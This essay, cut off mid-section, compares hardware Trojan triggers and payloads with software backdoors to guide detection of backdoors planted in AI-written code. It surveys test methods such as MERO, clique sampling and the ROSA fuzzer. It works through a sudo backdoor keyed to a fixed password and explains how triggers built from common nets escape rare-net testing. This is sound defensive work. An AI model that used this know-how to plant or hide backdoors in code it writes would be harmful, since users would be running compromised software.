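# Hardware Trojan triggers and payloads as a guide to finding backdoors in AI-written code

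## What triggers and payloads are, in chips and in programs

A hardware Trojan is a deliberate malicious change to a chip's design or manufacture. Engineers usually describe it as having a trigger, which is the condition that activates it, and a payload, which is what it does once active. The nearest thing in software is a code-level backdoor, which is functionality deliberately hidden in a program that gives undue access or power to anyone who knows how to activate it. Security researchers also use trigger and payload to describe backdoors.

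For years, hardware researchers have measured how often a set of tests activates a Trojan and how often the tests expose it. There are far fewer such figures for software. In *ROSA*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues (2025) released what they present as the first open benchmark for backdoor detection tools, which contains seventeen backdoors. The chip results would therefore be a useful guide to backdoors in programs, including those that somebody plants in code an AI system writes or reviews, provided that Trojans and backdoors are alike in the ways that determine whether a test finds them.

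### Who can insert a Trojan

Few firms make a chip from start to finish. A design house typically buys ready-made blocks of circuitry from suppliers, combines them with its own work using commercial design software, and sends the result to a foundry, the factory that produces the silicon. *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits* (Shakya, He and colleagues, 2017) treats the block supplier, the design house and the foundry each as a possible attacker. Within the design house, the threat could come from a rogue employee or the design software. The paper defines seven attack models, one for each combination in which at least one of the three parties is untrustworthy.

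According to Dupuis, Flottes and colleagues (2018), in *Protection against Hardware Trojans with Logic Testing*, researchers at first thought the foundry was the most likely attacker because so much manufacturing had moved to low-cost locations. If only the foundry is suspect, the design house can use its own clean design to compute the chip's correct outputs, but if the Trojan came in with a purchased block, the design itself is corrupt and may not provide a standard for testing. A trusted reference, which hardware engineers call "golden", is a chip, design or program version that the defender believes to be clean and compares with a suspect one. Dupuis and colleagues point out that "golden" can refer either to real Trojan-free chips, which are needed for measurements of power consumption or signal delay and are extremely hard to obtain, or to a list of correct outputs, which is all that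 tests of logic values require.

Discovering a hardware Trojan late is also expensive. Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2026) note in *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* that a Trojan in finished silicon cannot be patched, so the product has to be recalled. A software vendor can often fix a backdoor by sending out an update.

### A small Trojan, worked through

A digital chip is a network of logic gates connected by wires, which engineers call nets. At any moment, a net carries either 0 or 1. Some nets switch constantly, while others, called rare nets, seldom take one of their two values in normal operation. Large circuits have many rare nets. In an Ethernet controller with 102,669 nets, Shakya and colleagues calculated that 7,003 had less than a one in a hundred chance of switching, and 99 had less than a one in ten thousand chance.

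*MERO* (Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, 2009) gives an example of a Trojan that alters a signal, *S*, only when three other internal signals have the values *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = 1 at the same time. Suppose that *a* is nearly always 1, that *b* and *c* are nearly always 0, and that *S* carries one bit of a result towards the chip's output pins. The attacker needs one extra gate that outputs 1 only when *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = 1, and another that inverts *S* when the first gate outputs 1, making the result wrong. The three-way condition is the trigger and the inversion is the payload.

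If the signals are independent, the chance that a random test pattern activates this Trojan is the product of three separate chances:

*p* = *p*(*a* = 0) × *p*(*b* = 1) × *p*(*c* = 1)

If a trigger needs three nets at rare values, and each net takes its value in one pattern in ten, the trigger fires about once in a thousand patterns. If each net does so in one pattern in a hundred, the trigger fires about once in a million. Ordinary factory tests are of limited help because they look for single nets stuck at 0 or 1, which a tester can check by setting one net at a time. A Trojan's trigger needs several nets to hold particular values at the same time. Dupuis and colleagues count more than four million combinations of two, three or four nets in a set of only 100.

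A test can activate the Trojan without revealing it. Suppose *S* feeds an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, and the other input is 0. The gate outputs 0 whether or not *S* has flipped, so a tester watching the output pins sees no error. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore report two figures. Trigger coverage is the share of sampled Trojans that a set of tests triggers. Trojan coverage is the share that the tests trigger and whose effect reaches a point the tester can observe.

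Chakraborty and colleagues use "payload" for the node that a Trojan affects, but Dupuis and colleagues use it for the Trojan's action, which is the sense that carries over to programs. *TrojanLoC* (2025) sorts these actions into changed functionality, leaked information, denial of service and degraded performance. Of the Trojans that Shakya and colleagues built for other researchers to test their methods on, 35 change functionality, 34 deny service, 24 leak information and 3 degrade performance, with some counted in more than one group.

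### Triggers with memory, and Trojans without triggers

The three-signal Trojan is combinational, meaning its trigger depends only on current signal values. A sequential Trojan contains memory, so its trigger depends on what has happened before. *Contrastive Graph Convolutional Networks for Hardware Trojan Detection in Third Party IP Cores* (2022) gives a simple example, a detector that fires when one signal reads 1, 0, 1 on successive ticks of the chip's clock. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a three-bit counter that advances each time *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 at a clock tick, and corrupts *S* when it reaches a certain count. The counter has eight states, so a tester may have to produce that condition eight times to be sure of activating the Trojan.

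In *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection*, Jain, Zhou and Guin (2021) add a variant in which the condition needs to occur only once. It starts the counter, which then advances with the clock and delivers the payload later. They also describe analog triggers. In one design, a small capacitor gains charge whenever a nearby wire switches, and the Trojan activates when the wire switches so often that charge builds up faster than it leaks away. They consider this related to the sequential Trojan because it also needs repeated events or a delay.

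All of these triggers are rare, but how rare varies widely. Shakya and colleagues publish activation probabilities for individual Trojans in their collection. If we treat each probability as the chance of activation per random test pattern, and assume a million patterns a second, the average waits are as follows.

| Trojan | Probability of activation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Serial-port circuit, combinational trigger | 1.59 × 10⁻⁷ | about 6 seconds |
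| Serial-port circuit, sequential trigger | 8.47 × 10⁻¹¹ | about 3 hours |
| Ethernet controller, trigger that matches a 16-bit value | 6.43 × 10⁻²³ | about 500 million years |

Sixteen bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, would match the trigger by chance once in 65,536 patterns. The Ethernet figure is much smaller because its trigger bits seldom take the required values. If the bits are independent, the figure implies roughly a 4 per cent chance for each one. A claim that a method finds "rarely triggered" Trojans is hard to interpret without the trigger probability.

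Some Trojans have no trigger. These always-on Trojans are active as soon as the chip has power, and Shakya and colleagues list 11 of them beside 79 triggered ones. A payload that constantly produced wrong outputs would soon be noticed. *Automatic Hardware Trojan Insertion using Machine Learning* (2022) points out that the payload of an always-on Trojan has to act in non-functional ways to stay hidden, for instance through the current a chip draws or the heat it gives off. A Trojan also need not add logic. One in Shakya and colleagues' collection widens a wire so that it interferes with its neighbours, and another narrows the power lines in one part of the chip.

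Tests that search for rare triggers cannot find an always-on Trojan by activating it, however long they run. Always-on Trojans are therefore a coverage gap for these tests, meaning a class of Trojans or backdoors that a detection method misses systematically, not just occasionally for lack of time.

### A password in sudo

On Unix-like systems, sudo lets an authorised person run a command with another user's rights, often those of root, the administrator account. Kokkonis and colleagues use an invented backdoor in sudo as their running example. The program first checks the password properly and stores the result. A few added lines then compare the password with the fixed string "let_me_in", which is the trigger, and on a match they replace the stored result with success, which is the payload. Anyone who knows the string can act as any user, including root, on every machine that runs the altered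 program.

Fuzzing is the software counterpart to applying test patterns to a chip. It is automated testing that runs a program on very many generated inputs, often steering them towards code not yet reached. Any such test also needs an oracle, the rule for deciding whether something has gone wrong. For a chip with a trusted reference, any output that differs from the expected one is a failure. Most fuzzers instead detect failures by checking for crashes. A fuzzer could enter the nine characters into sudo and record nothing amiss, because sudo runs the command without crashing, just as it does after any correct password. Kokkonis and colleagues therefore devised a different oracle.

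The sudo case resembles the flipped bit that an AND gate blocks, except that the bit's effect never reaches the chip's output pins, while the effect in sudo is plainly visible but the test's own rule does not flag it.

### The four parts of a software backdoor

Thomas and Francillon (2018), in *Backdoors*, divide a backdoor into four parts, more than the chip researchers use for a Trojan. The input source is where the activating value comes from, such as a network connection or the system clock. The trigger is the test that this value must satisfy. The payload is whatever then takes the program to the fourth part, a privileged state in which the attacker has access that the system should have refused. Thomas and Francillon argue that a backdoor needs all four parts to work.

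| Part | Three-signal circuit | sudo example |
|---|---|---|
| Input source | Whatever drives *a*, *b* and *c* | The password the user enters |
| Trigger | *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = 1 together | The password equals the fixed string |
| Payload | The extra gate inverts *S* | The added line replaces the verdict with success |
| Privileged state | None required | The command runs with another user's rights |

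The bottom row does not match because the definitions differ. Thomas and Francillon define a backdoor by the access it gives to privileged functions or information, whereas a hardware Trojan may simply produce a wrong result or stop the chip. A program rigged to corrupt its own calculations on a certain date has a trigger and a payload in the hardware sense, but it falls outside their definition of a backdoor. Software payloads can also be more open-ended than an inverted bit. Four of the eleven real backdoors that Thomas and Francillon analyse run whatever commands the sender supplies, so the harm depends on what the attacker sends.

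One way to define a deliberate backdoor is to model a program as a finite-state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them. This approach distinguishes four versions of the program: the developer's, the one that runs, the one the user expects, and the one an analyst reconstructs by taking the program apart. A deliberate backdoor is present in the developer's version and the running program but absent from the version the user expects.

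A trigger is explicit when an ordinary branch in the code leads from it to the payload, as in sudo, where anyone who reads the right lines will see it. Other triggers arise from a bug and have no such branch. In a buffer overflow, for example, a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for an input, and a carefully chosen input can exploit this to push the program into states that its code does not specify. A backdoor can combine both kinds, as in a login sketched by Thomas and Francillon, where one particular username leads to a flawed password check.

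Their notion of deniability rests on this distinction. If the step from trigger to payload is explicit, they class the backdoor as intentional. If the step depends on a bug but there are non-technical grounds for thinking that someone planted the bug, the backdoor is deniable. Without such grounds, it is an accidental vulnerability. Nothing in the code distinguishes a deniable backdoor from an accident, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as version-control records that can show who made a change and when. They cite the failed attempt to backdoor the Linux kernel in 2003, where such records helped. Hardware has the same difficulty, and Shakya and colleagues remark that engineers can model defects but not intention.

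All eleven of the real backdoors had explicit triggers, and by this test none was deniable. These cases show that crude backdoors reach the market, but they cannot show that subtle ones are uncommon, because the sample includes only backdoors that somebody had already found and recognised as such. A backdoor that passed for a bug would probably have been recorded as an ordinary vulnerability. Thomas (2018), in *Backdoor Detection Systems for Embedded Devices*, describes the documented cases as generally simplistic, with hard-coded credentials the most obvious example, and complains of a sheer lack of real samples.

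An explicit branch does not establish motive either. Thomas reports that manufacturers often attribute such discoveries to accident or to debugging functions left behind after development. Kokkonis and colleagues accept that a backdoor can be unintentional in this way and give forgotten debug access as an example, but Thomas and Francillon's rule would call it intentional. It is clear that somebody wrote such code deliberately, but harder to establish whether they meant it to stay there.

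### What counts as finding one

Thomas and Francillon consider a backdoor detected only once an analyst has reconstructed the trigger, the payload, a path from the rest of the program into the trigger, and a path from the trigger to the payload. This standard is reasonable because a trigger or a payload can be innocent on its own. Programs often compare inputs with fixed strings, and a routine that opens an administrator's session may have a legitimate use.

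They examined four detection tools and found that none took full account of all four parts. One, HumIDIFy, looks for behaviour that a given type of program should not show. It does not model triggers, so it cannot tell a hidden function from an unusual one that only legitimate users can reach. Another, Weasel, assumes that a program has a single input. It would miss a backdoor in Tenda routers, because the backdoor listened on a different network port from the one the router's web server normally used.

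Chip tests must also meet two conditions, activating the Trojan and making its effect visible, but the tester doesn't need to understand as much. One wrong output is enough to reject a chip, even if the engineer never learns what the trigger was. The software definition is a sensible standard for a completed diagnosis, but it is too strict for raising an alarm, because a suspicious comparison or an unexplained administrator session can be enough for a reviewer to know where to look.

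### Whether there must be a trigger

Thomas and Francillon write that all backdoors "must be triggered". The chip taxonomies don't require a trigger. Dupuis and colleagues classify a Trojan as either triggered or always active, and Shakya and colleagues give always-on Trojans their own branch. But hardware researchers don't all agree, and Whitten and colleagues write that "every trojan consists of a trigger and a payload".

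This is partly a matter of wording. Thomas and Francillon are concerned with access, which someone has to act to obtain. One of their eleven cases is a D-Link router that ran any command sent to a certain page, with no login. They count the request as the trigger, although it contains no secret. A trigger in their sense can be trivially easy to satisfy, so knowing that a backdoor has one doesn't tell us how rarely it fires.

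The rest of the disagreement is real, because some software backdoors need no trigger. Someone can weaken a program's random number generator so that the secret keys it produces are easier to guess on every run. Thomas acknowledges that such cryptographic backdoors are a serious threat but leaves their detection out of the thesis. Thomas and Francillon concede that their model would have trouble with a deliberate side channel, which leaks information through a by-product of computation such as timing. These are the closest software equivalents of the always-on Trojan, and a search that starts by looking for triggers does not cover them.

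Even when a backdoor has a clear trigger, as the one in sudo does, the trigger's rarity may not predict how hard the backdoor is to find. A blind guess at nine printable characters succeeds about once in 95⁹ tries, or 6 × 10¹⁷, so the sudo password is far rarer than either of the serial-port triggers. Yet Kokkonis and colleagues explain that recent fuzzers can split a comparison with a fixed string into single bytes and solve them one by one. With 256 possible values for each byte, nine bytes then take at most 9 × 256 = 2,304 tries in the ideal case. But a chip tester with a clean design knows the right answer to every test, while a fuzzer that checks only for crashes will try the working password and carry on. Detection rates measured on chips may therefore be too low for some backdoors in programs and too high for others, even if trigger and payload describe both chips and programs well.

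## Testing chips for rare triggers, and what the coverage figures show

Trigger coverage and Trojan coverage are measures of logic testing, in which a tester applies input patterns to a chip, or to a simulation of one, and compares the outputs with the correct ones. The tester can apply all of the roughly one million possible patterns to a circuit with 20 inputs and no memory, but a circuit with 128 inputs has about 3 × 10³⁸, so the tester has to choose which patterns to apply.

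Factory tests look for single stuck nets, so they need only a short list of patterns and leave most combinations of nets untried. Automatic test pattern generation (ATPG) software writes these tests. In *DETERRENT*, Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues (2022) ran a commercial ATPG program on a small processor with 23,511 gates. The 796 patterns it produced activated none of the 100 Trojans they had inserted, each triggered by a combination of four rare nets.

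A tester also cannot write one pattern for every possible trigger. In a circuit of only 451 gates, Chakraborty and colleagues count about 10⁹ possible triggers of up to four nets, and about 10¹¹ Trojans when they include the choice of which net the Trojan alters. Looking only at rare nets shortens the list, but not by enough. Gohil and colleagues count about 20 million ways to choose four nets out of 150. In *Scalable Activation of Rare Triggers in Hardware Trojans*, Lyu and Mishra (2021) give about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ possible triggers of eight nets chosen from 1,000 rare nets. But a single pattern sets every net in the circuit to some value, so it can satisfy a great many possible triggers at once. The methods below differ mainly in how they look for such patterns.

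### How MERO chooses its tests

Chakraborty and colleagues' method is called MERO, short for "multiple excitation of rare occurrence". It needs a clean description of the circuit and works as follows.

1. Simulate the circuit with 100,000 random patterns and record how often each net is 0 and how often it is 1. A net counts as rare if it takes one of its values in no more than a fifth of the patterns.
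2. For each pattern, count the rare nets that take their rare values, and put the patterns with the highest counts first.
3. Go down the list, flipping one input bit at a time. Keep a flip only if it brings more rare nets to their rare values, ignoring nets that have already done so *N* times.
4. Add the altered pattern to the test set if it raises the tally of at least one rare net that is still short of *N*. Stop when every rare net has reached *N*.

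The method does not aim at any particular Trojan. It relies on the idea that if each rare net takes its rare value often enough, the nets that make up an unknown trigger will at some point do so together. Chakraborty and colleagues work out how often this should happen. Suppose a trigger needs *q* nets to take their rare values, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*_q. In *T* patterns, the first net takes its rare value about *T*·*p*₁ times. For that to reach *N*, *T* must be at least *N*/*p*₁, so we can write *T* = *c*·*N*/*p*₁, where *c* is 1 or more and depends on the test set. If the nets are independent, the whole trigger fires with probability *p*₁·*p*₂·…·*p*_q per pattern. Multiplying this by *T* gives the expected number of activations:

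*S* = *c* · *N* · (*p*₂ · *p*₃ · … · *p*_q)

With *c* = 1, *N* = 1,000 and every probability equal to 0.1, the test set has 10,000 patterns and the results are as follows.

| Nets in the trigger | Expected activations, *S* | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | almost certain |
| 4 | 1 | about 63% |
| 6 | 0.01 | about 1% |

Each extra net divides the expected number by ten, and the tester can only make up for it by raising *N* tenfold, which takes roughly ten times as many patterns.

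MERO activates more triggers in real circuits than the formula predicts, because the nets are not independent and MERO favours patterns that set many rare nets together. Lyu and Mishra ran MERO on a circuit called c5315 with eight-net triggers, using nets whose rare values came up less than one time in ten. The formula, with the same values as before, gives an expected 0.0001 activations per Trojan, but MERO activated 50.6 per cent of the Trojans. About half the triggers were still not activated, even though every rare net in the circuit had reached its quota of 1,000.

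MERO clearly outperformed random testing in its original experiments, which used the ISCAS benchmarks, a set of small public circuits that most later studies also use. For two-net triggers, MERO's test sets averaged 14,534 patterns, about 85 per cent fewer than the 100,000 random patterns they started from, with similar or better coverage. The advantage was greatest for sequential Trojans. Chakraborty and colleagues built counters that advance each time a two-net condition occurs, and tested them on three circuits. On the hardest circuit, adding a 32-state counter cut the trigger coverage of random patterns from 94.20 to 48.59 per cent, but MERO's only from 95.91 to 79.80 per cent.

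### From repeated activation to compatible sets

MERO's weakness is that it starts from random patterns. If a net is so rare that none of them comes close to setting it, flipping single bits is unlikely to help. Lyu and Mishra counted activations and found that MERO's tests almost never set the rarest nets in most of their circuits, while they set more common ones many thousands of times.

Their own method is to find which rare nets can take their rare values at the same time. They draw a graph with a point for each rare net and a line between two points if some input pattern sets both nets to their rare values. The nets of any workable trigger must form a clique, a group of points that are all joined to one another, because a pattern that activates the trigger sets all of them to their rare values at once. But not every clique is a workable trigger, since three nets may be compatible in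 pairs while no pattern sets all three to their rare values. This can be checked with a satisfiability solver, a program that either finds inputs meeting a list of logical conditions or establishes that there are none.

A pattern that satisfies a large group of nets activates every trigger made from nets in that group. A group of 200 nets contains about 55 trillion possible eight-net triggers. Lyu and Mishra prove that one pattern for each satisfiable group to which no other net can be added would activate every possible trigger built from the listed nets, and that no smaller set of tests could. Finding all such groups takes too long in a large circuit, so they sample groups instead, which loses the guarantee of activating every trigger. Their program picks a rare net at random, keeps adding others as long as the solver can satisfy the whole group, and turns the result into a test.

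Clique sampling covered an average of 93.1 per cent of eight-net triggers across nine circuits, compared with 30.7 per cent for the same number of MERO tests and 13.4 per cent for a larger number of random tests. The gap was widest on a memory controller, where clique sampling activated 98.6 per cent of the triggers and MERO activated none. On one circuit, all three methods reached 100 per cent because so many of its rare nets can take their rare values at the same time.

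Gohil and colleagues build similar groups with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Their program adds one rare net at a time and receives a reward equal to the square of the group's size, so each added net brings a larger reward than the last. A solver then turns the largest distinct groups into test patterns. Trigger coverage for four-net triggers averaged 95.75 per cent across only four circuits. The headline saving, 169 times fewer patterns than earlier methods, is an average over seven circuits, and two of them account for nearly all of it, with savings of 663 and 514 times. The saving on the other five ranged from almost nothing to about five times, and the median of all seven was 1.6 times. Both averages leave out the 23,511-gate processor, where the program needed 19 times fewer patterns than clique sampling but activated slightly fewer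 Trojans, 97 per cent against 100.

Factory software can also do this work if given a different target. Jayasena and Mishra (2023), in *Scalable Detection of Hardware Trojans using ATPG-based Activation of Rare Events*, use an ATPG program to detect a hypothetical defect that leaves a rare net stuck at its usual value. To expose the defect, the program must find a pattern that sets the net to its rare value. Repeated runs with extra constraints give *N* different patterns for each rare net, including nets that random patterns never reach. This version averaged 94.2 per cent Trojan coverage on seven circuits, and another version, which looks for cliques, reached 100 per cent on all seven.

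Ranking the methods by these percentages would be wrong, because the experiments differ in the size and rarity of the triggers and in what they count.

| Experiment | Sampled triggers | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Lyu and Mishra, nine circuits | 8 nets | Trigger coverage: MERO 30.7%, clique sampling 93.1% |
| Gohil and colleagues, four circuits | 4 nets | Trigger coverage: clique sampling 83.5%, reinforcement learning 95.75% |
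| Jayasena and Mishra, seven circuits | 1 to 6 nets | Trojan coverage: MERO 29.8%, clique sampling 72.8%, ATPG with cliques 100% |

The same method can give very different results on the same circuit. On the circuit c2670, Chakraborty and colleagues report that MERO's Trojan coverage is 96.33 per cent for two-net triggers and 90.17 per cent for four-net triggers. Jayasena and Mishra report 27.6 per cent, using the same value of *N*, the same rarity threshold and almost the same number of rare nets. Their sample includes triggers of five and six nets, but this probably explains only part of the difference. New methods tend to get their best results in the papers that introduce them, which usually compare them with older methods reimplemented by people who did not develop them.

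### Larger chips and processors bought as finished parts

The benchmark circuits are also tiny, so complete coverage of seven of them is weak evidence about a whole production chip. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) puts the usual benchmarks at 10³ to 10⁴ gates and production designs at 10⁶ to 10⁸. Both simulation and solving become much slower as designs grow. When Jayasena and Mishra moved to larger designs, MERO failed above about 100,000 signals, and clique sampling could not finish even the smallest version of a circuit for AES, a standard encryption algorithm. Their method for setting each rare net *N* times still worked on a processor with nearly 500,000 signals. For cliques, however, they had to compare the methods on smaller modules taken from the large designs, using only the 130 rarest signals in each.

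All of these methods need the circuit's design, which the buyer of a finished processor does not have. In *COVERT*, Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) therefore study a different processor whose design is public. They run ordinary programs on it in simulation, identify signals that seldom change, and trace each to an event that would mean the same thing in other processors with the same instruction set, such as a particular kind of memory fault. A language model then writes a short program to cause the event. The system compiles and simulates the program, and if it fails, returns the error to the model for another attempt.

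Hasan and colleagues used 368 events from one open-source processor to generate about 500 test programs. They ran these on two other processors, whose designs they treated as unknown. One shared the first processor's instruction set and the other followed a similar design philosophy. For the rarest 5 per cent of events, trigger coverage was over 80 per cent on both. That is a good result for a tester without the design, but the tests only reach triggers that correspond to events the purchased chip shares with the first processor. A trigger that depends on a feature peculiar to the purchased chip could fall outside the 368 events.

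### Whether triggers are harder to find than payloads

Whitten and colleagues note that detecting a Trojan depends on both how rare its trigger is and whether its payload reaches an observable output. Most of this research concentrates on activating the trigger, so the coverage figures support a narrower conclusion than that triggers are harder to find than payloads.

A test cannot detect a Trojan that it has not activated, so Trojan coverage can never exceed trigger coverage. Lower Trojan coverage therefore does not show that observing a payload's effect is harder than activating its trigger. The table gives a more useful breakdown of Chakraborty and colleagues' figures, dividing the sampled Trojans into those that never activated, those that activated without any visible effect, and those that the tests detected. All rows are averages over eight circuits, except the last, which is for c2670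 alone.

| Tests | Nets in trigger | Never activated | Activated, effect not seen | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory (ATPG) | 2 | 25.4% | 16.4% | 58.1% |
| Factory (ATPG) | 4 | 80.3% | 6.3% | 13.4% |
| Random | 2 | 1.2% | 10.7% | 88.2% |
| Random | 4 | 11.3% | 16.4% | 72.3% |
| MERO | 2 | 0.6% | 5.4% | 94.0% |
| MERO | 4 | 6.5% | 10.7% | 82.8% |
| Random, c2670 | 2 | 1.3% | 44.9% | 53.8% |

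Factory tests miss Trojans mainly because they fail to activate them. When a trigger uses four nets instead of two, average trigger coverage falls from 74.56 to 19.69 per cent, and Trojan coverage falls from 58.14 to 13.37 per cent. About 93 per cent of the four-net Trojans that escape detection never activate. The tests detect about two in three of the four-net Trojans that do.

The other tests show the reverse pattern. Random patterns and MERO activate most of these Trojans, and most of the ones they miss were triggered without any visible effect. On c2670, random patterns activated 98.66 per cent of the two-net triggers but detected only 53.81 per cent of the Trojans, so almost all the Trojans they missed had been triggered without being observed.

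MERO detected 96.33 per cent of the Trojans in that same sample, although trigger coverage had almost no room to rise and the method is not designed to make effects visible. The likely explanation is that when a Trojan fires often, the rest of the circuit is in a different state on many of those occasions, and in one of them the wrong value may reach an output. Trigger coverage does not reflect this, because it counts a Trojan as activated whether it fires once or a thousand times. A tester can also try to make the effects easier to observe. On a small circuit, c432, Chakraborty and colleagues raised Trojan coverage by 6.5 per cent by choosing test patterns based on how many nets they made observable as well as how many they triggered. Adding five observation points to the circuit raised it by about 4 per cent.

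Later studies often leave observation out. Lyu and Mishra report only trigger coverage, as do Gohil and colleagues. Jayasena and Mishra compare the outputs of a clean and an infected circuit, but they assume that activation leads to a mismatch and give a single figure for both activation and mismatch. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) are the most explicit. In *AdaTest*, they assume that the defender knows the correct response to every test and can observe some sign of the Trojan once it is active. This is reasonable for a paper about generating tests, and their method gives some weight to how observable the rare nets are. But under this assumption, a high activation rate is counted as a high detection rate.

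In the AdaTest results, MERO has 100 per cent trigger coverage and 50 per cent Trojan coverage on c5315 and c7552. This gap is not necessarily further evidence of the observation problem, because Chen and colleagues define trigger coverage as the percentage of trigger nets that the tests identify, not the percentage of Trojans whose whole trigger fires. Each net could take its rare value in a different pattern without the Trojan ever activating. The AdaTest table also has circuits where Trojan coverage is higher than trigger coverage, which would be impossible under Chakraborty and colleagues' definitions.

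When a trigger needs several rare nets and the tests do not target rare combinations, most of the Trojans that escape detection have never been activated. This does not show that payloads are easy to find, because the tests in these experiments checked only for wrong outputs, and nobody searched the designs for payloads or triggers.

Chakraborty and colleagues also used payloads that were easier to detect. Each put a wrong value on one randomly chosen net, and the testers had a clean circuit to compare against. The paper also assumed that the tester could load and read the circuit's internal memory cells directly, which makes it easier to trigger a Trojan and observe its effect. The figures do not cover always-on Trojans or payloads that leak a key through the chip's power consumption while every output stays correct.

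### If the attacker does not use rare nets

A coverage figure is a share of a sample of Trojans, and in all of the experiments above the researchers built the sample from rare nets or rare events. Chakraborty and colleagues justify this by assuming that conventional tests will detect triggers made from more common nets. Jayasena and Mishra similarly argue that ordinary validation would probably activate such triggers. This is convincing for small triggers. If two independent nets each take the required value in 30 per cent of patterns, both will do so in 9 per cent, and almost any set of tests would activate the Trojan.

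The argument weakens as the trigger grows. Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos (2016), in *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic*, object that an attacker can make a rare condition by combining conditions that are not particularly rare. If twenty independent nets are each 1 half the time, all twenty are 1 in about one pattern in a million, yet none would appear on a list of rare nets. This requires extra gates and wiring, which make the Trojan easier to detect by measuring power or delay. For this reason, Lyu and Mishra expect attackers to keep triggers small.

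If an attacker uses common nets, the defender loses the guidance that made these methods better than random testing, and the published coverage figures no longer apply. *TroLL* (2023) describes triggers that avoid rare signals and finds that tests targeting rare signals can miss them. When a trigger mixes rare and common signals, the defender loses only part of that guidance. Lyu and Mishra's tests activated a published Trojan in which five of the 14 trigger signals were not rare. Once a test has set the nine rare signals to their trigger values, the other five only have to match theirs by chance. If each independently did so half the time, all five would match in one out of 32 such tests.

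Designers can also reduce the number of rare nets before anyone inserts a Trojan, because circuits that compute the same function can differ considerably in how rare their nets are. In *Design for Trust Utilizing Rareness Reduction*, Jayasena and Mishra describe a small circuit whose rarest net takes its less common value 18 per cent of the time. A simpler circuit with the same function raises this to 25 per cent. They then used design software to make five larger circuits as compact as it could, which reduced the area by 5 to 12 per cent and the number of rare nets by 3 to 12 per cent. Generating tests took 6 to 14 per cent less time with MERO and 18 to 28 per cent less with clique sampling. Trojan coverage, which they measured on one circuit, improved with both methods. The gains are modest, but designers often want more compact circuits anyway. The gains also depend on the same assumption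 that attackers will use rare nets, since removing them does nothing about a trigger made from common ones.

Voyiatzis and colleagues instead assume that the trigger depends on only a few of the chip's inputs. Their method, combinatorial testing, comes from software testing and treats the circuit as a black box. For a circuit with 128 inputs of interest, 11 tests are enough to include every combination of values on every pair of inputs. Covering every set of eight inputs in the same way takes 17,544 tests, although there are about 366 trillion such combinations. In their experiments on an AES circuit, the 17,544 tests activated every Trojan they tried with a trigger of up to eight inputs, usually dozens or hundreds of times.

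Random tests did about as well. In one case, the 17,544 designed tests activated an eight-input Trojan 67 times, and the same number of random tests activated it 71 times. Both counts are close to the 69 expected by chance, since eight freely chosen bits match a fixed pattern about once in 256 tries. An eight-bit trigger is hard to activate when it depends on internal nets that seldom change, but not when the tester can set all eight bits directly. The designed tests have the advantage of guaranteed coverage. For five-input triggers, the designed set covered all 8.5 billion possible patterns, while a random set of the same size missed about 3.3 million.

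The guarantee covers only triggers that check no more input bits than the tester designed the set to cover. A trigger that compared all 128 bits with one secret value would fire on one input in 3 × 10³⁸, so neither set of 17,544 tests would have a realistic chance of activating it.

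## Running programs to find backdoors

To find a backdoor by running a program, a tester needs an input that activates it and an oracle that detects that something went wrong, just as in chip testing. In *Static Detection of Application Backdoors*, an early paper on the subject, Wysopal and Eng considered most application backdoors impossible to find this way, because they rely on secret data or functions that a tester would not know to try. They recommended inspecting the code instead. Fuzzers have since become much better at working out secret values, but the tester still has to notice the backdoor once it is active. Kokkonis and colleagues built ROSA, a detection tool based on an existing fuzzer, to solve this second problem.

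### Guessing a trigger one byte at a time

Trying all 256⁹ possible values of the nine-byte sudo password would take about 150 million years at a million guesses a second. A fuzzer that can confirm each byte separately needs at most 2,304 tries in the ideal case. Each extra byte multiplies the work of blind guessing by 256 but adds at most 256 tries for such a fuzzer.

AFL++, the fuzzer inside ROSA, starts with sample inputs, called seeds, alters them at random and runs the program on the results. It records every jump from one block of code to another. If an altered input causes a jump that no earlier input caused, AFL++ saves it as a new seed to alter further. An ordinary comparison of nine bytes has only two outcomes, so an input with eight correct bytes causes the same jump as one with none. Once AFL++ has split the comparison into single bytes, an input whose first byte is correct causes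 a new jump and becomes a seed for finding the rest. Another technique works out which bytes of the input reach the comparison and changes them to match the expected value.

The figure of 2,304 is idealized because the fuzzer isn't told which bytes matter and also spends time altering the rest of the input. In practice, ROSA took just over eight minutes on average to find the sudo backdoor.

MERO and the later methods for chips have no equivalent feedback, because they work from a clean design that does not contain the Trojan's gates. If a pattern satisfies three of the four nets in the attacker's trigger, these methods cannot detect that it is close. A fuzzer runs the suspect program, backdoor included, so the code that checks for the trigger also guides the fuzzer towards it. This advantage disappears if the program hashes the input (scrambles it into a fixed-length value) before comparing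 it, because a nearly correct guess then produces a completely different hash and the fuzzer gets no useful feedback.

### Why a working backdoor does not crash

Many fuzzers add sanitizers to their crash detection. Sanitizers are checks that stop a program when it misuses memory. They would not catch the sudo backdoor either, because comparing two strings and changing a variable are valid operations. A backdoor that crashed the program would give the attacker no access and might attract attention.

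Ordinary fuzzing is therefore better at finding the more deniable kind of backdoor. Kokkonis and colleagues point out that developers can find "bugdoors", bugs planted for later use, with the same tools that find accidental bugs. An explicit backdoor is easier to recognise by reading the code, but these tools don't flag it.

Few programs come with the list of correct outputs that a clean chip design provides, so ROSA uses a metamorphic oracle, which checks whether an expected relation holds between the results of two inputs and doesn't require the correct output for either. ROSA expects similar inputs to have similar effects outside the program. For instance, all wrong passwords should make sudo print an error message. The password "let_me_in" is wrong according to sudo's specification, but it makes the altered program run a command.

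ROSA observes these effects through system calls, the requests a program must make to the operating system to open a file, send data or start another program. A payload that opens a command shell or deletes files therefore has to make system calls. They serve much the same purpose as the output pins in a chip test.

### How ROSA compares inputs

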